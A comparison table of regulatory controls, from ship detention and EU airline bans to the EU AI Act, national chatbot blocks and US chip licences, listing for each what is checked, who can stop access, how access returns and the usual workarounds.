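| Control | What officials check | Who can stop access | How access returns | Main ways round it |
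|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship detention | The condition of the ship and its crew | The port state | The owner repairs the ship and an inspector confirms it | Avoiding strict ports |
| EU airline ban | The airline's safety and its home authority's oversight | The European Commission, after member states' experts vote | The airline or authority proves lasting improvement | Hiring aircraft and crew from an approved airline |
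| EU AI Act | The provider's documents and risk management, and sometimes the model | The European Commission | The provider agrees to binding commitments, but there is no set procedure after withdrawal | Not selling in the EU, publishing weights or using the model internally |
| National block of a chatbot | A specific harm, such as misuse of personal data or sexual images | A data protection or communications authority | The company changes the service or promises to | VPNs, other hosts and downloaded copies |
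| US chip licence | The buyer, the intended use and the chip's performance | The US Commerce Department | Officials grant a new licence or remove the buyer from a restricted list | Smuggling, renting chips abroad or buying from other suppliers |
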